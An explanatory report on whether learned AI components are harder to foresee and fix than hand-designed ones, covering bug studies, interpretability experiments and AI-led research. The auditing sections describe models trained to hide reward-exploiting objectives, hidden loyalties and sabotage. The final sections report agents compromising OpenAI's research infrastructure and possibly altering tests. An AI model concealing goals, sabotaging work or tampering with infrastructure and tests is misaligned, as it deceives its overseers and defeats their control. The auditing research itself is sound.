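|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | No | |
| 3 | No | |
| 4 | Yes | 2 of 4 = 0.50 |
| 5 | No | |

The usual formula averages the shares at the ranks where faulty files appear, which gives (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75 for this report. If a second report has one faulty file and the tool ranks it third, its average precision is 1/3, or 0.33. The mean over the two reports is 0.54.

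Jahan and colleagues used 1,795 reports from deep learning frameworks, libraries and tools, and 1,795 from conventional projects, all in the programming language Python.

| Tool | Deep learning projects | Conventional projects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLocator | 0.314 | 0.459 | −32% |
| BLUiR | 0.257 | 0.385 | −33% |
| BLIA | 0.355 | 0.539 | −34% |
| DNNLOC | 0.408 | 0.595 | −31% |

DNNLOC ranked a faulty file first for 47% of the deep learning bug reports and 62% of the conventional ones. The gap narrows for a developer who is willing to check ten files, since DNNLOC placed a faulty file in the top ten for 79% of the deep learning reports and 86% of the conventional ones.

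For three of the four tools, much of the gap seems to come from the kind of project, so learned components may not be the main reason for it. Jahan and colleagues judged that 35% of a sample of bugs from the deep learning projects had nothing to do with deep learning. On bugs of this kind, the three tools still scored 19% to 24% lower than on bugs from the conventional projects. The fourth tool, DNNLOC, scored about the same on both.

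The label "deep learning bug" also covers some ordinary programming errors. In one example, a program that splits text into pieces for a language model turned "seq2seq" into "seqseq". Jahan and colleagues classed this as a model bug, although the fault was in code that merges characters. Of two bug-localization tools, DNNLOC ranked the faulty file first, while BLUiR ranked it 131st because it favored other files that contained the word "seq2seq".

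### Causes outside the project

The four tools can only point to files within a project, but some bugs originate outside it. Jahan and colleagues call a bug extrinsic if it comes from a change in the operating environment, a change in requirements, or a fault in someone else's library. They read 385 bug reports from deep learning projects and 385 from conventional projects, and found that 40% of the deep learning bugs were extrinsic, compared with 10.65% of the conventional ones.

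The 40% covers all the bugs in those projects, including bugs unrelated to deep learning, 48% of which were extrinsic. The published figures for each type imply that about a third of the deep learning bugs were extrinsic, which is still three times the conventional share. The share was 82% among GPU bugs but only 22% among training bugs, the most common type. Dependence on particular hardware and fast-changing libraries therefore seems to explain the high share better than anything about learning from data.

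Extrinsic bugs, which have external causes, were harder for the tools to locate in both deep learning and conventional projects. In deep learning projects, DNNLOC scored 0.334 on extrinsic bugs and 0.486 on bugs with internal causes. Its score on bugs with internal causes was almost the same in conventional projects, at 0.505. This would suggest that external causes explain most of the gap between the two types of project, but the scores are inconsistent. DNNLOC scored 0.595 on all conventional bugs, which is higher than its score on either the extrinsic or the internal ones. The separate scores came from repeated samples of 100 bugs, which may not have been representative.

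These tools rely heavily on matching text, so their scores measure how well a report's wording identifies a file. A developer who knows the project may find a GPU bug quickly even if the report and the code share no words.

### Resolution times in two studies

Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of real issues in open-source machine learning projects*, compared 147 ML issues (entries in a project's public list of problems and requests) with 147 non-ML issues. They took equal numbers of each kind from each of 27 projects, so a project with slow developers would affect both groups equally. The median time to resolve an issue was 25 days for ML issues and 11 days for the others. The fixes were about the same size, with medians of 88 and 80 changed lines.

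*Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) compared 109 ML bugs with 119 others from 40 systems. Fixes for ML bugs took more commits (saved sets of changes) and changed more lines, but the time to fix did not differ significantly (p = 0.423).

Both teams compared times with the same rank test, so their results fit on one scale:

effect = share of pairs in which the ML item took longer − share in which it took less time

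Lai and colleagues found an effect of 0.17, and Morovati and colleagues found 0.06. If every ML item is paired with every non-ML item and ties are split evenly, the ML item was slower in about 59% of pairs in the first study and 53% in the second. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.30 according to the first study, and from about −0.09 to 0.21 according to the second. These ranges overlap widely, so the studies may not conflict.

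If there is a real difference between them, the sampling could explain it. Morovati and colleagues did not match the two kinds of bug within each project. Of their ML bugs, 83 came from projects that use the PyTorch framework and 26 from projects that use TensorFlow or Keras. For the other bugs the numbers were 32 and 87. Suppose that ML bugs always take five days longer, but that PyTorch projects work faster:

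| | ML bugs | Other bugs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch projects | 15 days | 10 days |
| TensorFlow and Keras projects | 35 days | 30 days |
| Average over all the bugs in the study | 19.8 days | 24.6 days |

ML bugs would then seem to take five days less on average, although they took longer in both groups of projects. These times are invented to show how an unmatched sample could hide a real delay.

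The two teams also defined their groups differently. Lai and colleagues counted an issue as ML if its title contained a machine learning keyword and its fix changed a file that used one of three deep learning frameworks. This included requests for improvements as well as bugs, and they found that some issues open for more than 200 days were non-urgent improvements. Morovati and colleagues read each report, labelled a bug as ML if it affected an ML component, and discarded 158 of 386 reports because they did not describe real bugs. If ML projects receive many requests for non-urgent improvements, Lai and colleagues' definition would make ML issues look slower to resolve.

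Both studies counted the days from when an issue was opened to when it was closed, and developers may not have worked on it for most of that time. Morovati and colleagues suggest that developers may have given ML bugs priority, which would hide the extra effort these bugs take. The experiment on bugs in C programs avoided this problem by asking participants how many minutes they had spent on each bug.

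### More commits and more review

The evidence on the size of fixes is also mixed. Morovati and colleagues tested ten measures of how complex a fix was. They found a clear difference in the number of commits (p < 0.001) but a much weaker one in changed lines (p = 0.033). A result that weak can easily arise by chance in ten tests, and Lai and colleagues found no significant difference in changed lines.

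The extra commits may be due to closer review rather than to ML bugs being harder to fix. Developers merged 13.7% of the ML fixes without review, compared with 37.8% of the others, and ML fixes also had more reviewers. Reviewers often ask for changes, which can add commits. Developers may have been more cautious because ML code is harder to get right, or because fewer of their colleagues understood it.

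Morovati and colleagues also checked how often developers reopened closed bugs, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether repairs last. Developers reopened 5.45% of ML bugs and 4.2% of the others, or about six bugs and five. The difference was not significant, but with so few cases the study could have missed even a doubling of the rate. The debt argument predicts a different kind of failure, in which a fix breaks something else, and developers would probably report that as a new bug instead of reopening the old one.

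### Where the 3% figure comes from

Developers usually need to reproduce a bug before they can diagnose it. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, repeat a claim that only 3% of deep learning bugs are reproducible. The claim comes from the 2022 paper by Morovati and colleagues, who were building defect4ML, a collection of bugs for testing debugging tools. They examined 1,777 bugs from GitHub and kept 62, or 3.5%. From Stack Overflow they examined 1,296 and kept 38, or 2.9%. (The paper's introduction gives 5.3% and 3.34% for the same two shares.)

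These are the shares of bugs that suited the collection, and a bug could be unsuitable for many reasons. Morovati and colleagues removed bugs that lacked the data or library versions needed to reproduce them, but they also removed bugs from old versions of Python, bugs from frameworks other than TensorFlow and Keras, and bugs unrelated to machine learning. Their filters eliminated all 169 bugs in the collection published by Humbatova and colleagues. Morovati's team also kept checking bugs until they reached their target of 100.

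Shah and colleagues tried to reproduce 165 deep learning bugs and succeeded with 148, or 90%. Their sample was biased toward bugs that are easier to reproduce. They used a Stack Overflow question only if it included code and had an accepted answer, and they left out posts that gave no performance figures for the faulty model. They drew the sample from 668 bugs, including the 100 from defect4ML, which Morovati and colleagues had already reproduced. If those 100 were represented in proportion, they made up about 25 of the 165.

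Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of all reported ML bugs that developers could reproduce. A better estimate would start from a random sample of reports and exclude only those that don't describe an ML bug. To show whether ML bugs are unusual, researchers would also have to try equally hard to reproduce a sample of ordinary bugs.

Shah and colleagues tried to reproduce reported deep learning bugs, and almost none appeared when they ran the posted code unchanged. They had to generate input data, rebuild the network from its description or remove settings that newer software no longer accepted. If a bug caused poor results but no error message, they ran the code five times with different random seeds and counted the bug as reproduced if the average result was within 5% of the reported one. They gave half of a group of 22 developers a list of useful edits and information for reproducing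 bugs. Those developers reproduced 23% more bugs than the others and took 24% less time. Better bug reports could therefore remove part of the difficulty.

Checking a fix can be as hard as reproducing the bug. Only ten of the GitHub bugs in defect4ML came with tests that could confirm the fix. For the rest, Morovati and colleagues had to trust the developer's description or the accepted answer on Stack Overflow. In their own tests, they often ran the faulty and fixed versions ten times each and compared the averages, because a network's accuracy varies between training runs.

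Bugs in AI agents are even harder to reproduce. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) extends the technical debt argument to systems that plan, use tools, store memories and act on other software. A fault in ordinary software is usually reproducible, but an agent may take different steps each time it runs. Averaging the results of five runs may not work either, because the first run can change a file or a stored memory that the second depends on. The paper proposes ways to measure and simulate the resulting costs but doesn't compare how long developers take to fix agents and ordinary programs.

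### Failures that don't count as bugs

The direct comparisons cover only faults that someone reported and developers fixed in code or configuration. Lai and colleagues included an issue only if developers had closed it with a change to the project's code. They acknowledge that developers can solve some ML problems by retraining on different data, which needs no code change, so their method would miss those cases.

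These studies contain little about unwanted behaviour in trained weights. The horse classifier that relied on a source tag had no faulty line of code, and neither did the Google Photos network that mislabelled Jacky Alciné. Humbatova and colleagues compared their taxonomy of 92 types of real fault with the artificial faults that researchers use to evaluate tests for neural networks. Some of the artificial faults directly alter a trained network's weights, and none of the real types corresponded to those. This is unsurprising, since developers rarely edit weights by hand. When a network learns unwanted behaviour in training, a taxonomy of developers' mistakes can at most list a cause, such as unbalanced data.

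None of the studies compares a hand-designed component with the learned one that replaced it. Jahan and colleagues compared deep learning software with unrelated conventional projects. Lai and colleagues and Morovati and colleagues compared ML code with surrounding code that does a different job, such as user interfaces. A higher bug count or a slower fix could therefore reflect the difficulty of the job rather than the use of ML.

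Stockfish would allow a closer comparison, because the project kept its hand-written and learned evaluations side by side for five releases. Researchers could collect the bugs that developers traced to each evaluation and compare how long the fixes took and how many lasted. They would have to allow for the age of the code, because developers had been removing bugs from the hand-written evaluation for years before they added the network.

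## Experiments on whether readable models help people catch errors

Unlike the bug studies, some experiments isolate the effect of readability by showing people the same model with its workings visible or hidden. They test whether people who can read a component foresee and correct more of its failures, as the worry about replacing hand-designed components assumes. That assumption has some support. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites work by Kulesza and others as evidence that users debug a model better when they understand how it behaves. The best-known supporting example comes from medicine.

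### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recount that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset a network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.)

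A less accurate program, which learned explicit rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

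The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get prompt care and so appear to be at low risk. So the team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

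Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. This kind of model learns a curve for each fact about a patient, and a grid of values for some pairs of facts, then adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + sum of f_j(x_j) + sum of f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here p is the probability of death. If a patient's risk is 10% before the model accounts for asthma, subtracting 0.3 from the log-odds lowers it to 7.6%. If a doctor redraws the term so that asthma adds 0.3 instead, the risk becomes 13%. A doctor can also delete the term without biasing the remaining predictions, because each term averages zero over the training patients.

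The additive model had 56 terms and scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy. Its graphs revealed two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. Both patterns were found before anyone had used the model on patients.

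This is a case study without a comparison group, and the people reading the graphs were experts who already knew about asthma. A test score would not have exposed the error, because the test patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer but not a doctor choosing a treatment. Deleting one term may leave part of the pattern in related terms, such as wheezing, so whoever edits the model has to check those too.

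### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested people who had not built the model. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some workers saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two-fact and eight-fact versions predicted the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

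People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had.

The model added $350,000 to the price for every bathroom. To test whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. The table shows whether people who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who didn't.

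| Experiment | Participants | Design | Smaller correction when weights were visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to the US median | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first made their own estimate | No difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Two-fact model only | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No difference (p = 0.996) |

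Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, since the difference disappeared when a message drew attention to the layout. But someone has to know which cases need such a message, so the researchers suggest training a second model to flag unusual ones.

The participants were members of the public working with one simple model, so engineers might do better. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the model's weights, and they note that detailed debugging would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights therefore helped the researchers foresee a failure but made participants worse at catching it in a single prediction. This fits the pneumonia case, where experts inspected the whole model before anyone relied on it.

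Explanations of individual decisions have also had mixed results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study of people judging the sentiment of reviews and found that most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could work out alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) surveys experiments in which incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, less accurate.

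### Professionals who trusted the graphs

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues tested data scientists with two tools. One draws the graphs of an additive model, and the other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had prepared six common problems and asked a question about each. Participants found only 2.5 of the six on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion in an answer counted as finding the problem. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, but only one noticed that three names referred to the same type of employer.

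In another problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. The graph showed a spike at 38, and four people were suspicious. One who wasn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw graphs with scrambled labels, which made the least important inputs look the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Few people in either group mentioned suspicions about the data or the model. People who used the additive model read their graphs more accurately than people who used SHAP, so readability helped them understand the model, but most of them still didn't question it.

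### Cues people knew about and cues they didn't

Developers often can't replace a neural network with an additive model, so they use tools that explain the network after training. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such tools reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. They planted one of three cues in the training images for one label: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other images made it predict that label more than 85% of the time.

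The researchers tested heat maps, which mark important pixels as relevance maps do, and two other kinds of explanation. One measures how much an output depends on a concept the user names, and the other ranks the training images that most influenced a decision. On images with the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it, but they also tended to do so for clean networks that ignored the tag. On images without the tag, the maps did not reliably show that a network was faulty. All the maps did poorly with the blur.

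In a blinded study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew about the possible cues beforehand. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
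| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who were warned and saw the results for named concepts rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and named concepts still helped somewhat, lowering the median rating by a point to a neutral 3, but that rating would not necessarily stop a release.

These results seem to conflict with those from the horse classifier, where relevance maps exposed a source tag that nobody had suspected. This may be because many of the horse photos carried the tag, so some maps were bound to show it, whereas Adebayo and colleagues measured detection of unknown cues on images that lacked them. Heat maps can reveal an unknown cue if it is visible and the inspector happens to look at images that contain it.

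*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares models with and without a cue and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. But developers who don't know about a cue will rarely have a model they know to be free of it. A newer method, the sparse autoencoder, splits a network's internal activity into features that people can label. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, sparse autoencoders show promise for simple cues but often fail on unfamiliar kinds of data.

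### Audits of models with planted faults

In a blind audit, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and others did this in 2025 with a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the success rate of similar teams could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

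People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have built AI agents that can run the same audit many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent solved the same audit in 13% of runs. It tended to get stuck on its first ideas, and combining findings from many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were essential. These rates may be too optimistic because Anthropic had used this audit to develop the agent.

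Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty, in 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, and did not look inside the audited model.

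Tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sometimes the agent had good evidence and misread it. For example, while investigating a model that cheated on programming tests, the agent received sparse autoencoder features about programming competitions but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made better use of the tools.

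An audit can also fail because the planted fault rarely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that only seven of 13 AuditBench models showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than an unmodified model. The unmodified model was Qwen3-14B, whereas the main AuditBench results come from versions of Llama 3.3, so the check doesn't directly explain those results.

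Auditors have done better when they knew what kind of fault to look for. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a researcher at Anthropic had two hours to decide which of five models had been trained to undermine the company's work. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by tossing a coin for each model.

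The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three faulty models. It had flagged revealing conversations with the other two, but these barely changed the averages. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.07. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This was a fairly easy test, because the developers had not trained the models to hide their behaviour.

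### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases of language models behaving unexpectedly, mostly in response to real user prompts. An AI agent then proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

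The researchers used such results to test three tools that read internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. A second agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate, although all three had helped in earlier audits. The result was the same with predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output included that causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

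Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves a conspicuous trace, such as a concept that isn't in the prompt, and that ordinary faults don't. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of this trace, because the task also changed. Auditors of planted faults had to discover a behaviour, while these agents already knew the behaviour and had to predict its cause.

Editing the prompt was enough to diagnose the Gemma error without reading the network's weights, and a full investigation cost only about $1 to $2. This method works when the behaviour has already appeared and the investigator can change the suspected cause. A developer who wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test may have no way to change that factor alone, and then still depends on tools that read the network's internal activity.

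## What the past substitutions imply for AI designed by AI

Developers now leave much of the work of building AI systems to AI agents. If learned components were harder to foresee and fix than hand-designed ones, AI systems that other AI systems design might be harder still. That inference needs four premises:

1. Past substitutions made developers worse at anticipating or repairing failures.
2. This happened because people no longer wrote the component themselves.
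3. AI-led design takes people further from writing the system.
4. Tests and tools will not make up for the loss.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 24% chance (0.7⁴). The conclusion could still be true for another reason, for instance if more capable systems became better at hiding their faults.

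### Whether developers lost anything

Translation and web filtering are the best evidence for the first premise. Engineers could correct a phrase table or C4's word list one entry at a time, but they usually have to retrain a neural translator or a learned filter to correct it.

These examples concern diagnosis and repair. There is much less evidence on how well developers anticipated failures, because they rarely wrote down before a launch which failures they expected. The people who built hand-designed systems also missed many problems, including the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag. Learned components often failed less, so developers had fewer failures to repair. The premise that developers lost the ability to trace a fault to one part and edit only that part is fairly safe, but it is unproven that they became worse at foreseeing faults.

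### Flint on design and search

The second premise needs a reason why authorship would matter, and Flint (2020) gives one in *Search versus design*. Flint uses "design" to mean building things up from materials people understand. In search, which includes training a neural network, people specify an objective and let a program try many candidates.

Flint describes design as a loop of two activities. Construction joins parts until something works. Factorization then rearranges the result into pieces that each have a simple and accurate description, which Flint calls a story. For example, a programmer who uses a database needs to know only that a certain command adds a row to a table. A story is accurate enough if people who rely on it are not harmed or surprised.

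Search only constructs programs and keeps whichever score best, and a tangled program can score as well as a tidy one. Most possible programs are tangled, so Flint expects search to produce tangled ones unless developers also optimize for comprehensibility. With a tangled program, people have no explanation of how it works to check and must rely on testing, which Flint considers adequate only for simple products. Flint compares this with the US aviation regulator, which approves a new aircraft based on both test results and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

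By this reasoning, the explanation of how a part works matters more than who wrote the part. Lion supports this, since a machine found it and people could still explain most of it after simplifying the code. So does the additive pneumonia model, whose curves were learned from data but which doctors could read and correct. Human authors can also believe a false explanation. While writing a small program, Flint assumed an error code meant a login problem, as it usually does, and spent some time changing the login method. The service was returning that code for projects that did not exist yet.

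The second premise is therefore more plausible if it claims only that developers lost some control because nobody had a simple and accurate description of the new part. Developers could avoid this loss if machines produced each part together with a story explaining it. Flint proposed automating design to achieve this, but in 2020 knew of no way to do it.

### Sutton's case for search

Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, had argued a year earlier in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building in human knowledge is a losing strategy. He observed that computing power keeps getting cheaper and that search and learning can use almost any amount of it. Human knowledge helps at first, but methods built around it eventually stop improving.

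Sutton took his examples from four fields. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced SIFT and other hand-designed features with deep networks.

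These cases are about performance, and Sutton does not discuss whether developers could foresee or fix failures. Flint agrees that search solves problems that design cannot, such as telling cats from dogs in photos. The two disagree about whether a highly capable system can have a simple and accurate explanation. Sutton calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and wants developers to build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. If Sutton is right, automated design would produce weaker systems than search, and companies would have a commercial reason to avoid it.

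The record is mixed. RandAugment replaced a learned policy of 100 numbers with two numbers and lost no accuracy, so some of the complexity that search produces is unnecessary. But in vision, nobody has found a short formula that matches learned features. Chess is an imperfect example of Sutton's lesson, because the strongest programs continued to combine massive search with hand-written evaluations for two decades after 1997. Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but thinks that in practice researchers who spend time on one have less for the other.

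### How much of the work AI does

The best evidence for the third premise comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, covers the company's code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, gives an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the same summer, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes a November update.

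| Measure | Company | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote, May | Anthropic | More than 80% |
| Research and development work that Claude led, August | Anthropic | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| Work that Claude did with full autonomy, August | Anthropic | None |
| Agent workdays per human workday, mid-August | OpenAI | 3.1 |
| Delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours finished without help, October | OpenAI | 46%, up from 23% in March |
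| Delegated tasks of 4–8 human hours finished without help, October | OpenAI | 35%, up from 13% in March |

Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. An error shared by both models would therefore affect the resulting index. OpenAI's rising success rates have a different weakness, because researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

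People still decide what to work on. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks there needed at least one human intervention. The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that research had sped up mainly because AI helped researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

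In a study at Anthropic, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and AI agents designed every experiment. The problem was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

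The third premise holds for methods more than for goals, but people may not keep setting all the goals. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI staff credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Readable code and the time to read it

An agent that designs a training method usually delivers it as code, which an engineer can inspect far more easily than a matrix of weights. The agent can also document each part, which comes close to the pairing of parts with explanations that Flint hoped to automate. Anthropic counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although not everyone agreed.

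Documentation can be easy to read and still be wrong. Flint discusses a method by Mike Wu and colleagues that trains a neural network so that a simple decision tree can approximate its outputs. In one task, the tree agreed with the network on 85% to 90% of test examples. Anyone who used the tree to predict the network's outputs would have been wrong on the other 10% to 15%. An agent's comments can mislead an engineer in the same way unless someone checks them against the code.

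That checking takes time, and the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read every line. An engineer who spends as long on review as before has only an eighth as much time for each line. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

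Anthropic also uses Claude for part of the code review. An automated reviewer checks every proposed change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic says its engineers wrote that older code. The reviewer might catch fewer of Claude's own bugs, because models from the same family may miss the same problems, much as KataGo and its practice partners misjudged rings in the same way. People see very little of what agents do. According to IT之家, monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent conversations a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

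### Whether testing can replace understanding

Supporters of systematic testing can cite Stockfish against the fourth premise. Its developers gave up a readable evaluation function and kept improving the program by testing each change over tens of thousands of games. Flint replies with a thought experiment about a neural network that sorts lists of whole numbers. The conditions for testing are nearly ideal, since the developer knows exactly what a correct answer is and can generate any number of examples. Flint would still not trust the network with people's lives, because some lists will always be longer than any in the test.

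A standard calculation gives the size of the problem. If a system passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, then with 95% confidence:

failure rate < about 3 / n

Three million correctly sorted lists would put the failure rate below one in a million, but only for lists like those tested. The calculation gives no limit for longer lists. An engineer who understands a written sorting program can prove that it works for lists of every length.

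Some results in AI research are much easier to test than others. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The checks would immediately catch any error they cover. It is much harder to test whether a newly trained model will behave well with millions of users, because they will give it tasks that no tester has tried.

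The Stockfish developers also had advantages that AI-led research may lack. They chose the substitution, changed the evaluation while leaving the search alone, wrote the rules for the test matches, and kept the old code for five releases. Agents may change the data, the optimizer and the objective in the same week, and may write the tests for all three. A score that agents can influence can be exploited, as reward models and automatic checkers were. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. An agent with such access might also be able to alter a test.

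Undoing a faulty change could also become harder. OpenAI was able to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it had kept the previous model, and companies can keep storing old models however they build new ones. But if hundreds of later changes depend on a faulty one, restoring the version that preceded it discards them all. Staff may also know less about the old methods by then. One OpenAI team that used to help researchers troubleshoot experiments has stopped holding office hours because agents now handle many of those problems.

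OpenAI showed that a company can still stop when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls. It also wrote that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace.

### When the weights are already opaque

For some failures, it matters little whether people or an AI designed the training, because nobody can read the weights of a large model in either case. A network that learns a shortcut from its training photos will do so whoever wrote the training program, and researchers would look for the shortcut with the same tools.

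For other failures, the design process matters because developers can't interpret the network's weights. They can still change one part of its training and see whether the fault disappears, but only if they know what changed and have the resources to train again.

Suppose a new model has a fault and its training differs from the previous model's in ten ways. If a single change caused the fault, developers can find it in at most four training runs by undoing half the changes, retraining, and repeating with the half that contains the cause. If two changes together caused the fault, there are 45 possible pairs, and halving can fail because the two changes may fall in different halves. OpenAI suspected such a combination in GPT-4o, after far fewer changes, which its own staff had chosen.

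Agents could also make the search easier, because they can log every change and don't tire of trying settings one at a time. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little other guidance. Claude tested one setting after another, found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that would normally take a person two or three days. Subtle faults in a model's behaviour would be harder to find this way than a crash, which is easy to recognize and quick to reproduce, because they may appear only after a long and expensive training run.

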